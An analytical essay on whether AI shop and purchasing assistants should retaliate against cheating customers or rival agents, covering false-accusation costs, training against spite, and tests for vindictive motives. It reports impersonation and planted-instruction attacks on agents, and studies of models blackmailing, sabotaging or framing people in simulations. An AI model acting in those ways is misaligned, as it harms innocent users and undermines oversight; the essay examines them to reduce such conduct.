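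Shapira and colleagues set out to prove that failures were possible, so their study can't show how often agents would fall for such deceptions. Newer models may also do better. Ash did well to resist several researchers who tried to impersonate its owner before one succeeded. But a framer can also keep trying, and a single success may be enough to ruin someone's reputation.

### Would better verification solve the problem?

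A supporter of retaliation could reply that these are security failures, and that developers should fix them instead of giving up on punishment. Some do have simple fixes. Shapira and colleagues note that Ash could have recognised its owner more reliably if its instructions had included the permanent number of the owner's account.

A second check would also correct most honest errors. Suppose the shop checks every flagged user again, with the same error rates but independent evidence. It would flag about 90 of the 95 cheats again, but only about 4 of the 198 innocent users. But if someone has framed 100 innocent users, and the same false evidence leads to the same wrong result in both checks, the 50 framed users whom the detector flagged stay on the list.

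| | Guilty users punished | Innocent users punished | Guilty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, no framing | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| One check, 100 users framed | 95 | 246 | 28% |
| Two checks, no framing | 90 | 4 | 96% |
| Two checks, 100 users framed | 90 | 54 | 63% |

The last row assumes that all false evidence would pass the second check, which is pessimistic. If half of it failed, the guilty share would be 76 per cent, but nearly all the innocent people the shop punished would still be victims of framing. This kind of check removes accidents much more effectively than deliberate deception, because a framer chooses the evidence that the assistant sees.

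Proof of identity can show which account sent a message, but not which member of a household typed it. It also can't show that a report is true, because someone can log in under their own name and lie about a neighbour. If the shop's own records show the wrong parcel, confirming everyone's identity may not reveal the mistake.

Shapira and colleagues also doubt that security measures can fully protect agents built on current language models. These models receive their owner's orders and the contents of documents both as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. The researchers therefore regard planted instructions as a structural problem that authenticating users would not solve. Ash's many refusals show that a model can often recognise a suspicious message from its content, but this helps less when an accusation looks like any other customer complaint.

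Stricter checks can also hurt honest people. The researcher who claimed to be Doug's owner offered other ways to prove it, including a photograph, but Doug refused them all because the researcher controlled them. Shapira and colleagues consider this reasoning sound, but point out that it would leave a real owner who had lost access with no way to regain the agent's trust. An impersonated customer at the shop would be in the same position, and would need a person with access to other evidence to hear an appeal.

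An appeal can undo some penalties but not others. A shop can pay a wrongly refused credit a week late, perhaps with an apology, but it can't make people forget an accusation they have already read.

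## Can an assistant resist exploitation without being vindictive?

A shop has fewer mistakes to undo if its assistant never imposes a penalty. When a customer falsely reports a broken parcel every week, the assistant can instead decline the claim, ask for proof, end the conversation, or leave the decision to a person or a published rule. None of these requires a wish to harm anyone, but each still allows some cheating.

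Refusing the fifth claim doesn't recover the credits already paid, which may come to 80 dollars. A liar also loses nothing when a claim is refused, so they may as well try again. If the assistant detects 95 per cent of false claims for 20 dollars, each attempt still earns the liar 1 dollar on average. Asking for a photograph makes lying harder, but a liar can break the goods before photographing them, and an honest customer may have already thrown the pieces away.

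Ending the conversation stops a customer from wearing the assistant down, but the customer can return with a new account. Staff can look at evidence the assistant can't see, but their time may cost more than the credit. A published limit of three instant credits a year doesn't require judging anyone's honesty, and it caps the loss at 60 dollars per account. A dishonest customer can still claim all three, and an honest customer who has more than three problems in a year will have to wait for the fourth credit.

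### Walking away from abuse

In 2025, Anthropic began letting some Claude models end a rare subset of persistently harmful or abusive conversations. Rost, Figlia and Wallraff (2025) mention this decision in *Stated Preference for Interaction and Continued Engagement (SPICE)* and test whether other models say they want to continue interacting with a user. Four small open models read short exchanges between a user and an assistant, then answered whether they would like to interact again with a user who behaved that way. They said yes for 97.5 per cent of friendly exchanges and 17.9 per cent of abusive ones.

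The unclear exchanges are more worrying for a shop, because the models answered yes in only 60.4 per cent of them even though the users had done nothing abusive. An assistant free to end any conversation might therefore abandon customers who are only terse or confused. In abusive exchanges, the models answered no about as often when they had not classified the user as abusive (17 of 21 cases) as when they had (109 of 131). A shop could require its assistant, before ending a conversation, to record what the customer did so that staff can check.

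These were answers to a question, and no model left a conversation. How a developer words the option to leave may also matter. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) lists several versions of such an offer, including one that asks whether the model has "felt disrespected" and others that let it "end this chat" or "disconnect from this user". Ending a chat suits an assistant that should not hold grudges, because the customer can start the next one on the same terms as anyone else. Asking about disrespect could encourage a model to see itself as someone users can injure.

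### What developers' written rules require

In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues say they want Claude to feel free to set boundaries openly when it faces insults, malice or sustained abuse. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has also expressed concern for Claude's "psychological security". That security would help Claude set boundaries without being vindictive, since an assistant that doesn't treat an insult as a threat has less reason to retaliate. Setting a boundary also differs from imposing a penalty, because it tells the user what the assistant won't accept from now on without punishing them for what they have already said.

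OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), includes preventing serious harm to users or others among its goals. That goal would count against a damaging public accusation, but less clearly against a slow or unhelpful reply. OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, and says the new version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization.

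Cornelißen reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that, under the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should remain correctable and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. The new version also adds a section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations, which could matter for grudges that depend on a stored record. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

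Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

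A model could obey rules about shutdown and still punish customers, because those rules deal with resistance to developers. A ban on hidden reasoning is more useful here, because an assistant that gives a liar deliberately poor answers usually has to conceal why. A model that followed the ban would have to punish openly or not at all.

Written rules also tend to be least clear in the cases where a developer most needs them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. To find difficult cases systematically, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two values, and gave them to twelve leading models. The models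 diverged sharply in more than 70,000 cases, with some favouring a value and others opposing it.

Many of these disagreements exposed conflicts in the version of OpenAI's Model Spec in use at the time. For example, the principle of assuming the user's best intentions often clashed with safety restrictions. The shop's assistant faces a similar conflict when a customer reports a fifth broken parcel. Zhang and colleagues also asked three models to judge whether responses followed the Spec. The judges' agreement with one another was only 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

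A rule such as "be firm but never vindictive" would probably cause the same trouble. Before training on it, a developer could give several models the rule, test them on hundreds of conversations with difficult customers, and see where their responses differ most. Those cases would show where the rule needs an example.

### Taking the reward out of harm

Training can make a rule harder or easier to follow. Macé and colleagues propose several changes to training that would weaken the pressures towards spite. One is to judge competing models by their own results instead of by their lead over each other. Another is to give a model some reward for benefiting others. Both amount to choosing the weight w in a score of the form

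own points + w × the other side's points.

If w is −1, only the model's lead over the other side counts. If w is 0, only the model's own total counts. If w is positive, the model also gains when the other side does well.

The earlier example of punishment shows how much this weight, w, matters. Punishing a liar took 1 point from the shop and 4 from the liar, so a punishment that prevents no later lies changes the score by −1 − 4w. That change is positive whenever w is below −1/4, so even a modest reward for staying ahead can make pointless harm raise the score. Declining a false claim keeps 2 points in the shop that would otherwise go to the liar, which adds 2 − 2w to the score. Each later lie that a punishment prevents adds the same amount, if the lie would have succeeded.

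| Weight w on the customer's points | Declining a false claim | Punishment that prevents nothing | Successful lies a punishment must prevent to pay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +4 | +3 | 0 |
| 0 | +2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −3 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | −5 | No number is enough |

Scoring the assistant on its own total makes pointless harm unprofitable, but the assistant can still learn to punish, because preventing a single lie makes up for what it loses by punishing. Giving customers' interests a weight of 0.5 makes punishment a last resort. At a weight of 1, the assistant cares about customers' interests as much as about the shop's, so it gains nothing by declining a false claim and is easy to exploit.

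Better detection would help at any weight between 0 and 1. If the assistant can recognise and decline the next lie, the shop gains nothing from preventing it, so training gives the assistant less incentive to punish.

Macé and colleagues also suggest replacing the zero-sum games that models train on, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills. For example, the assistant could practise finding a replacement that costs the shop less than a refund and suits the customer better, instead of haggling over a fixed refund. They would also remove games like Chicken, where a player known to be aggressive can make the other back down. Developers would have to show that models trained this way remained about as capable, or competitors would have little reason to do the same.

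### Filtering vengeful examples

A model that learns by imitation needs different treatment. Macé and colleagues suggest telling the people who write demonstrations what kind of conduct to show, and filtering out examples that could teach spite. However, a filter may misclassify firmness as hostility.

A supplier might collect 1,000 replies by shop staff to customers caught lying, of which 50 are vengeful, 200 are firm refusals and the rest give way. A filter that removes 45 of the vengeful replies might also remove 80 of the refusals because they sound harsh. The vengeful share would fall from 5 to 0.6 per cent, but the share of firm refusals would also fall, from 20 to 14 per cent, so a model that imitates the remaining replies would give in to cheats more often. The supplier should therefore count how many firm refusals the filter removes, as well as how many vengeful replies.

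Some spite doesn't show in the text of a reply. An employee who quietly moves known liars to the back of the queue may still write to them politely. To detect this, the supplier would have to compare how long liars and other customers waited for a reply.

### Searching for spite and penalising it

Filtering removes the spite that people put into the data, but not a harsh response that a model has learned and never had occasion to use, like grim trigger in a game where everybody cooperates. Macé and colleagues therefore suggest searching for inputs that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful responses to them. They point out that in some belief systems sinners suffer eternal torment, a form of retribution so extreme that nobody could have predicted it from evolutionary pressures alone. Developers may likewise have to look for spite instead of relying on theory to predict where it will appear.

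A second model could write the provocations for the shop's assistant. It might invent a liar who boasts about the money or one who begs for another chance, or it might give the assistant a new power to post public reviews. A judge would score each response, and training would penalise the spiteful ones. The second model would then look for provocations that still drew spiteful responses.

Whether an assistant learns to resist exploitation without being vindictive depends on the judge that scores its responses. The assistant will learn to give in if the judge penalises every firm response, or to punish politely if the judge looks only at wording. The judges used by Zhang and colleagues agreed moderately with each other, which suggests that a developer should at least compare several judges with human decisions before using their scores as a penalty.

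The assistant may also learn to behave well only in the situations the search has found. Anthropic ran into this problem while trying to stop a different kind of misconduct.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced blackmail and similar behaviour in simulations. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The researchers measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of test, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

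The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, keeping only responses in which it behaved well, but this had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the model to reason about ethics, and removed those instructions before training. The most effective set of instructions told the model to speak up against rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to people. Finally, they tried training on conversations in which a user faced a moral dilemma and the model only gave advice.

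| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

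The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, even though giving advice is quite unlike running a company's email. The quality of the data mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and when the researchers skipped this step, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

Training on test-like scenarios also did not improve results on separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice did better on an older version of those audits. Anthropic had used these scenarios to train the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like scenarios can make problems harder to detect without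 making the model much better.

If a supplier penalised spite in a thousand simulated disputes over parcels, the assistant might learn to be gracious only about parcels. The supplier's best test would also no longer be reliable, because the assistant had been trained on it. The supplier could keep some kinds of dispute out of training and use them only to check whether the assistant is gracious in those too.

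The supplier could also copy the advice method. In training, a human shopkeeper might ask the assistant what to do about a regular customer who has been cheating, and the assistant would explain why it is fair to refuse the false claims but not to ruin the customer's reputation. The assistant would practise thinking about cheats without having been cheated itself. Nobody has reported testing this method against vindictiveness, and blackmail to avoid shutdown is a different fault, so the supplier would have to check that it worked.

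### Stories about composure

Another Anthropic method is more relevant to the shop's problem. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. In the most successful version, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. One set of about 12,000 stories showed an AI setting healthy boundaries, managing self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Many of these stories were about awkward exchanges with users, and none was specifically about blackmail. Adding them reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the other documents alone.

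This gives some support to the hope that an assistant can be firm without being vindictive, because stories that included boundary-setting made the models less harmful. But the researchers are unsure whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked as well. They also measured misconduct rather than exploitability, so a model that became kinder but easier to cheat would have looked like a success.

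The benefits of a trained character may depend on the model recognising the character as its own. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then relied on what it had learned in pre-training about how AI systems behave, partly from science fiction. Shops often give their assistants a custom name and personality, so a supplier that tested for vindictiveness only under the model's usual name could underestimate it.

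### Would a less spiteful assistant be easier to exploit?

Macé and colleagues acknowledge that reducing spite could backfire, because other agents may offer worse deals to an AI system they think is less spiteful. They expect this effect to be small, since other agents may know little about what the system wants or may have already settled on their own policies. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

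Their argument seems sound for the shop if customers never knew that the assistant might take revenge, because removing a threat that nobody had noticed can't embolden anyone. It is weaker when a business customer's own AI agent has dealt with the assistant hundreds of times and can detect the change. The supplier would then need some other protection, such as a limit on credits, before training the assistant not to be spiteful.

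### A test for the motive behind a penalty

Developers still need a way to tell a useful punishment from a spiteful one. They could watch how the assistant treats a known liar while varying whether a penalty could still deter anyone, whether imposing it leaves the assistant worse off, and whether the liar has made amends.

The liar should return with a genuine claim that the shop has independently confirmed, because otherwise a refusal could be ordinary caution about someone who has lied before. In half the trials, the customer is closing their account and nobody will ever learn of a penalty. In the other half, the customer will be back and will know why the assistant refused. A language model gives up almost nothing when it writes an unkind reply, so the developer has to add a sacrifice artificially. The developer could allow the assistant a fixed number of actions a day, so that in half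 the trials a penalty uses up an action that it needs to help someone else. Half the liars have also repaid the money and apologised.

An assistant's response to each change would be evidence of its motive.

| Change | Fixed rule | Wish to deter | Wish to recover the loss | Wish to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty can't deter anyone | Still punishes | Stops | Continues until repaid | Still punishes |
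| The penalty uses up a needed action | Still punishes | Stops if the cost exceeds the losses prevented | Stops if the cost exceeds the money recovered | Punishes less, but accepts some cost |
| The liar repays and apologises | Still punishes | Usually stops | Stops | May continue |

No single row of the table is enough to show that an assistant is vindictive. An assistant that wants its money back will keep punishing when deterrence is impossible, and one that wants to deter may punish a liar who has apologised if other customers are watching. The most revealing case combines all three changes, so that the penalty deters nobody, leaves the assistant worse off and falls on a person who has already repaid. Only a wish to harm or a rigid rule would explain a penalty in that case. Giving the assistant a new way to hurt the customer, as suggested earlier, would help distinguish between these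 two explanations.

The three changes make eight combinations. With 50 trials of each, the developer can test each change by comparing 200 trials with it and 200 without it, enough to make a fall in the rate of punishment from 20 to 10 per cent unlikely to be chance. Detecting rare spite takes more trials. If the assistant punished in 2 per cent of the most revealing cases, 50 trials would miss it about 36 per cent of the time, and 150 trials about 5 per cent of the time. The developer should also include honest customers who make the same confirmed claims, because an assistant that sometimes refuses everyone is unreliable rather than vindictive.

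The assistant shouldn't be able to tell that it is in a study. When Rost and colleagues showed their models unclear exchanges as a single block of text, the models were willing to continue in 88 per cent of cases. An introduction about a scientific study cut this to 28 per cent. The introduction made little difference when the same exchanges were shown as an ordinary chat, so a realistic format may make a test less sensitive to its wording.

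To find out whether an assistant can be firm without being vindictive, the developer would have to add false claims to the test and record how many the assistant pays. The developer could then compare copies of a model trained in different ways. If the copies that paid the fewest false claims were always the ones that punished reformed liars, the two traits would be hard to separate with these training methods. A single copy that reliably turned down false claims and treated the reformed liar like any other customer would show that firmness doesn't require vindictiveness, at least in the situations tested.

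## When would a retaliating assistant be worth its risks?

Retaliation is worth adding to an assistant only if it prevents enough exploitation to outweigh the harm to innocent people and any harm from the disposition spreading to other behaviour. The comparison should start from what the shop can achieve without punishing anyone, for example by declining false claims and limiting credits. Retaliation pays if

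(r − m)L > nh + S.

Here L is what exploitation would cost the shop in a year if it did nothing about it. Non-punitive measures prevent a share m of that cost on their own, and a share r when the assistant also retaliates. The assistant punishes n innocent people a year, who each lose h on average. S is the expected harm from spread, which is the probability that the training makes the assistant harmful in other ways, multiplied by the resulting damage.

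Suppose, purely for illustration, that exploitation would cost 100,000 dollars a year. Non-punitive measures prevent 50 per cent of this loss, and adding retaliation raises the share to 60 per cent, a gain of 10,000 dollars. The detector described earlier wrongly flagged 198 innocent users. If each of them loses 60 dollars, the harm is 11,880 dollars, which exceeds the gain even without counting harm from spread. With a better detector that wrongly flags 99 people, the harm falls to 5,940 dollars, and retaliation is worthwhile only if the expected harm from spread is below 4,060 dollars.

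The shop can save 50,000 dollars without punishing anyone, so retaliation adds only 10,000 dollars. A developer who compared retaliation with doing nothing would instead credit it with the full 60,000 dollars and find it clearly worthwhile, even with 198 wrongful punishments.

The formula leaves out what guilty users lose. The detector caught 95 cheats, and counting their losses of 60 dollars each in full would add 5,700 dollars to the harm. Retaliation would then not be worth its risks even with the better detector. A shop that looked only at its own accounts would miss most of the cost of wrongful punishments, because innocent customers bear it.

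Different figures could favour retaliation. Suppose a wholesaler's assistant deals with a few dozen regular buyers whose identities it can confirm. Exploitation would again cost 100,000 dollars, but retaliation raises the share prevented from 50 to 70 per cent, and the assistant wrongly punishes two buyers a year, costing each 500 dollars. Retaliation then prevents another 20,000 dollars in losses and costs innocent buyers 1,000 dollars, so it is worthwhile unless the expected harm from spread reaches 19,000 dollars.

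### What nobody has measured

Nobody has measured any of these quantities for an assistant that retaliates against users.

| Quantity | Figure in the shop example | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of exploitation (L) | 100,000 dollars | Counts of insults and pressure, but not of polite fraud |
| Extra share prevented (r − m) | 10 percentage points | Games with and without punishment, but no comparison with photographs or credit limits |
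| Innocent people punished (n) | 198 or 99 | Calculations that depend on unknown rates of cheating and framing |
| Harm to each (h) | 60 dollars | None for customers whom an assistant has wrongly punished |
| Expected harm from spread (S) | Must be below 4,060 dollars | Experiments with other kinds of narrow training |

A shop could estimate the first four from a trial and a careful audit of its records. Spread is harder to estimate because it may be unlikely but very costly. If it would do 1 million dollars of damage, its probability could be no more than about 0.4 per cent to keep the expected loss within the limit of 4,060 dollars. A supplier would have to train about 740 separate copies of the model and find no spread in any to be 95 per cent confident that the probability was that low. Testing only the copy it plans to release would be cheaper, but would reveal only the kinds of harm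 testers thought to look for.

The closest measurement of the overall trade-off comes from games between people. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) had 7,100 participants decide how much to contribute to a common fund. They varied 14 features of the game, such as group size and whether players could talk, and compared otherwise identical games with and without costly punishment.

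On average, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players could give, but lowered the group's earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes fully. In a second set of games, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

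The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the second set, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in some settings and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in others. Whether players could communicate was the best single predictor of its effect, but most features mattered in combination. Alsobay and colleagues' statistical models predicted the results of new games better than experts did. A shop should therefore be wary of copying a punishment because it worked for another business or because an expert recommends it. The games also provide no evidence about spread, since nobody had trained the players to punish.

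An assistant might also punish more than the formula assumes. In *Outraged AI* (2025), language models and people could pay to punish someone for dividing 30 units unfairly. People punished more often as the split became more unequal, while the models' rate jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and stayed about as high through 20–10. The models were also less sensitive than people to the cost of punishing. OpenAI's o3-mini had about 12 times a person's odds of punishing. These are older models, but a shop's assistant that behaved this way could punish a customer who slightly exaggerated a scratch as readily as one who invented a broken parcel, so many of the people it punished would have done very little wrong.

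### An agent that bargains for its user

The case for retaliation is stronger when an assistant bargains for its user against other AI agents. Suppose a company's purchasing agent and a seller's agent can create 100 dollars of value by making a deal, and must agree how to divide it. The seller's agent can offer 1 dollar if the purchasing agent is known to accept anything above zero, but has to offer more if an unfair offer is likely to bring retaliation. An agent known never to retaliate might therefore get worse terms for its user.

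Some models behave better while the other side can respond. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. When the models knew a game would last ten rounds, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 54 per cent of the time up to the ninth. In the tenth, when nobody could punish it any more, it never cooperated. A model like this might treat every round as the last if its opponent never responded to bad treatment. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the final round.

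However, the opponents in the prisoner's dilemma could respond only by ceasing to cooperate. The purchasing agent can do much the same by buying elsewhere. It can also refuse any offer below a minimum set by its user, say 40 dollars, without wanting to hurt the seller. Neither is retaliation in the sense used here, because the seller has no right to the deal. Retaliation adds something only when refusing is not enough, for example if the seller has already been paid and delivers late, or if the seller's agent threatens to file false complaints unless the buyer pays more.

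A cooperative agent can also bargain firmly. Affonso found that more cooperative models did not demand smaller shares in bargaining games, and concluded that the two traits are independent. They may still be somewhat related, since Anthropic's models, which included the most cooperative ones, demanded 32 to 41 per cent in one game, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more.

### Would other agents notice?

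As described earlier, Macé and colleagues reply that other agents would respond little if an AI system became less spiteful. They still judge that reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm. They also think reducing spite matters most when an AI system's goals have gone wrong despite its developers' efforts. People would lose nothing if such a system got worse deals, because it would not be bargaining on their behalf.

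They also see a benefit in reducing spite, because a spiteful agent values the other side's losses and so has more reason to risk a destructive conflict.

The point about AI systems with the wrong goals doesn't apply to the purchasing agent, which works as intended and would pass any worse terms on to its user. For this agent, the answer depends on how many sellers would notice that it never retaliates, and how much they would change their offers. Suppose, for illustration, that sellers normally make offers worth 50 dollars to the user, but those who know that the agent never retaliates make offers worth 45. A retaliating agent always gets the 50-dollar offers but loses 3 per cent of its deals to feuds, so it averages 48.50. The agent that never retaliates does better as long as fewer than 30 per cent of sellers know this about it, because at 30 per cent its average is also 48.50 (50 − 0.3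 × 5).

Some evidence suggests that hard bargaining matters less than one might expect. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, some of whom had asked their agents to negotiate aggressively. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. After allowing for this, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices. They did not significantly change the chance of a sale either. By contrast, agents using a stronger model earned $2.68 more when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it, when the median price was $12.

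These traders were colleagues in a friendly market, and a study of this size could miss a modest effect. Aggressive bargaining is also different from retaliation. But the result suggests that a user may gain more from a capable agent than from an aggressive one.

Agents may also fail to use what they know about an opponent. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that agents with private information about the other side made softer opening offers and conceded more, so they did not get better prices. An agent that knew its opponent would never retaliate might also fail to use that knowledge.

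Other experiments suggest that agents do respond to an opponent's behavior. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Mukul Singh (2025) found that language models noticed and adapted within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategy during a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A seller's agent that deals with the purchasing agent every week could similarly learn that the purchasing agent never retaliates.

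Announcing a policy would have less predictable effects. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models plan privately, announce what they would do and then act. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. A promise never to retaliate, or a threat always to do so, would therefore affect some opponents much more than others.

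Hostility may not benefit the agent that uses it, even when opponents respond. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) used instructions to give buyer and seller agents different emotions and had them negotiate over 350 products.

| Buyer's emotion | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average discount when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 28.9% | 10.1% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% |
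| Fearful | 3.5% | 17.4% |
| Angry | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Sellers lowered their prices almost three times as fast for angry buyers as for happy ones. But angry buyers rejected almost every offer, and the few deals they made brought no discount on average. Deal rates were low partly because half the negotiations gave the buyer a budget below the seller's costs. The models were also old, and Luca and colleagues tested instructions to sound angry, not a trained disposition to punish. Still, a company would gain little from an agent that got sellers to lower their prices and then refused to buy.

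Other agents are most likely to notice that the purchasing agent doesn't retaliate if they deal with it for a long time. But in a long relationship, the purchasing agent can also threaten to take its business elsewhere, so it has less need to retaliate.

Threats are harder to deal with, because refusing to pay may lead the other side to carry them out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explores an alternative to retaliation called a surrogate goal, which is something harmless that an agent treats as seriously as its user's real interests. Suppose the purchasing agent treats a rival burning 500 dollars of its own money as seriously as the rival spending 500 dollars on false complaints. The rival can then get the same result by threatening to burn the money. If the bargaining fails, the rival loses its money and the user suffers no complaints. This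 makes threats less damaging but doesn't stop rivals from making them.

### One disposition in thousands of shops

A vindictive model can mistreat customers at every shop that uses it, while a vindictive employee can do so at only one. Suppose 1,000 shops each hire one person, and each person has a 1 per cent chance of being vindictive. About 10 shops will have a vindictive employee, and their customers can go elsewhere. If the shops instead all use a single model that has a 1 per cent chance of being vindictive, there will probably be no problem, but there is a 1 per cent chance of a problem in all 1,000. The formula treats the two risks as equal because the expected number of affected shops is 10 in both cases, but only the shared model could leave customers with nowhere else to go.

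Assistants in different shops would also make the same mistakes. An honest customer whose writing style looked suspicious to one assistant would look suspicious to all of them, and anyone who discovered how to frame a person could do it in every shop.

Scale has advantages too. Customers are more likely to have heard of a policy that thousands of shops share, which makes deterrence more plausible. A developer can also fix a fault in every shop's assistant with one update.

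An update can also introduce a fault. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3 per cent in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. A supplier that had estimated the risk of spread for one version of its assistant would need to estimate it again for the next.

### Would customers hit back?

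People can retaliate against an assistant that treats them unfairly, even at their own expense. In experiments with more than 6,000 participants, people gave up money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans, according to Dolan (2026) in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*. In the underlying paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam also found that punishing a machine restored people's sense of justice less consistently than punishing a human. They suggest that dissatisfied people might turn on innocent bystanders, which in a shop could mean the human staff.

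These participants were responding to unfair treatment, so the results apply most directly to honest customers whom an assistant has wrongly punished. Some customers who cheated might accept a penalty as deserved, but others would probably feel wronged too.

Unfair treatment may also make people more willing to cheat. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* reports that people behaved more unethically towards AI agents after an algorithm had discriminated against them. They expected to feel less guilty about it, and this explained the change better than anger or a belief that nobody would catch them. Guilt presumably keeps many customers honest even when lying would benefit them. An assistant that wrongly punished customers could weaken that guilt and so increase the exploitation its punishments were meant to deter.

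In the shop example with 99 wrongful punishments, the benefits of retaliation exceeded its costs by 4,060 dollars before counting spread. If half of the 99 people took revenge by making one successful false claim for 20 dollars each, the shop would lose 990 dollars. If a fifth of them also posted complaints that each cost the shop 200 dollars in sales, it would lose another 3,960. The costs of retaliation would then exceed its benefits by 890 dollars, even with no risk of spread. These figures are also illustrative, and nobody has measured how often people take revenge on a real shop's assistant.

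How an assistant responds to an angry customer could limit the damage. Dolan reports that people felt more strongly that justice had been done when a machine they had punished sounded hurt or promised fairer offers. A shop could have its assistant admit a mistake, pay the claim and explain what will change. Training it to sound hurt would be riskier, because the model could learn to treat itself as someone customers can injure.
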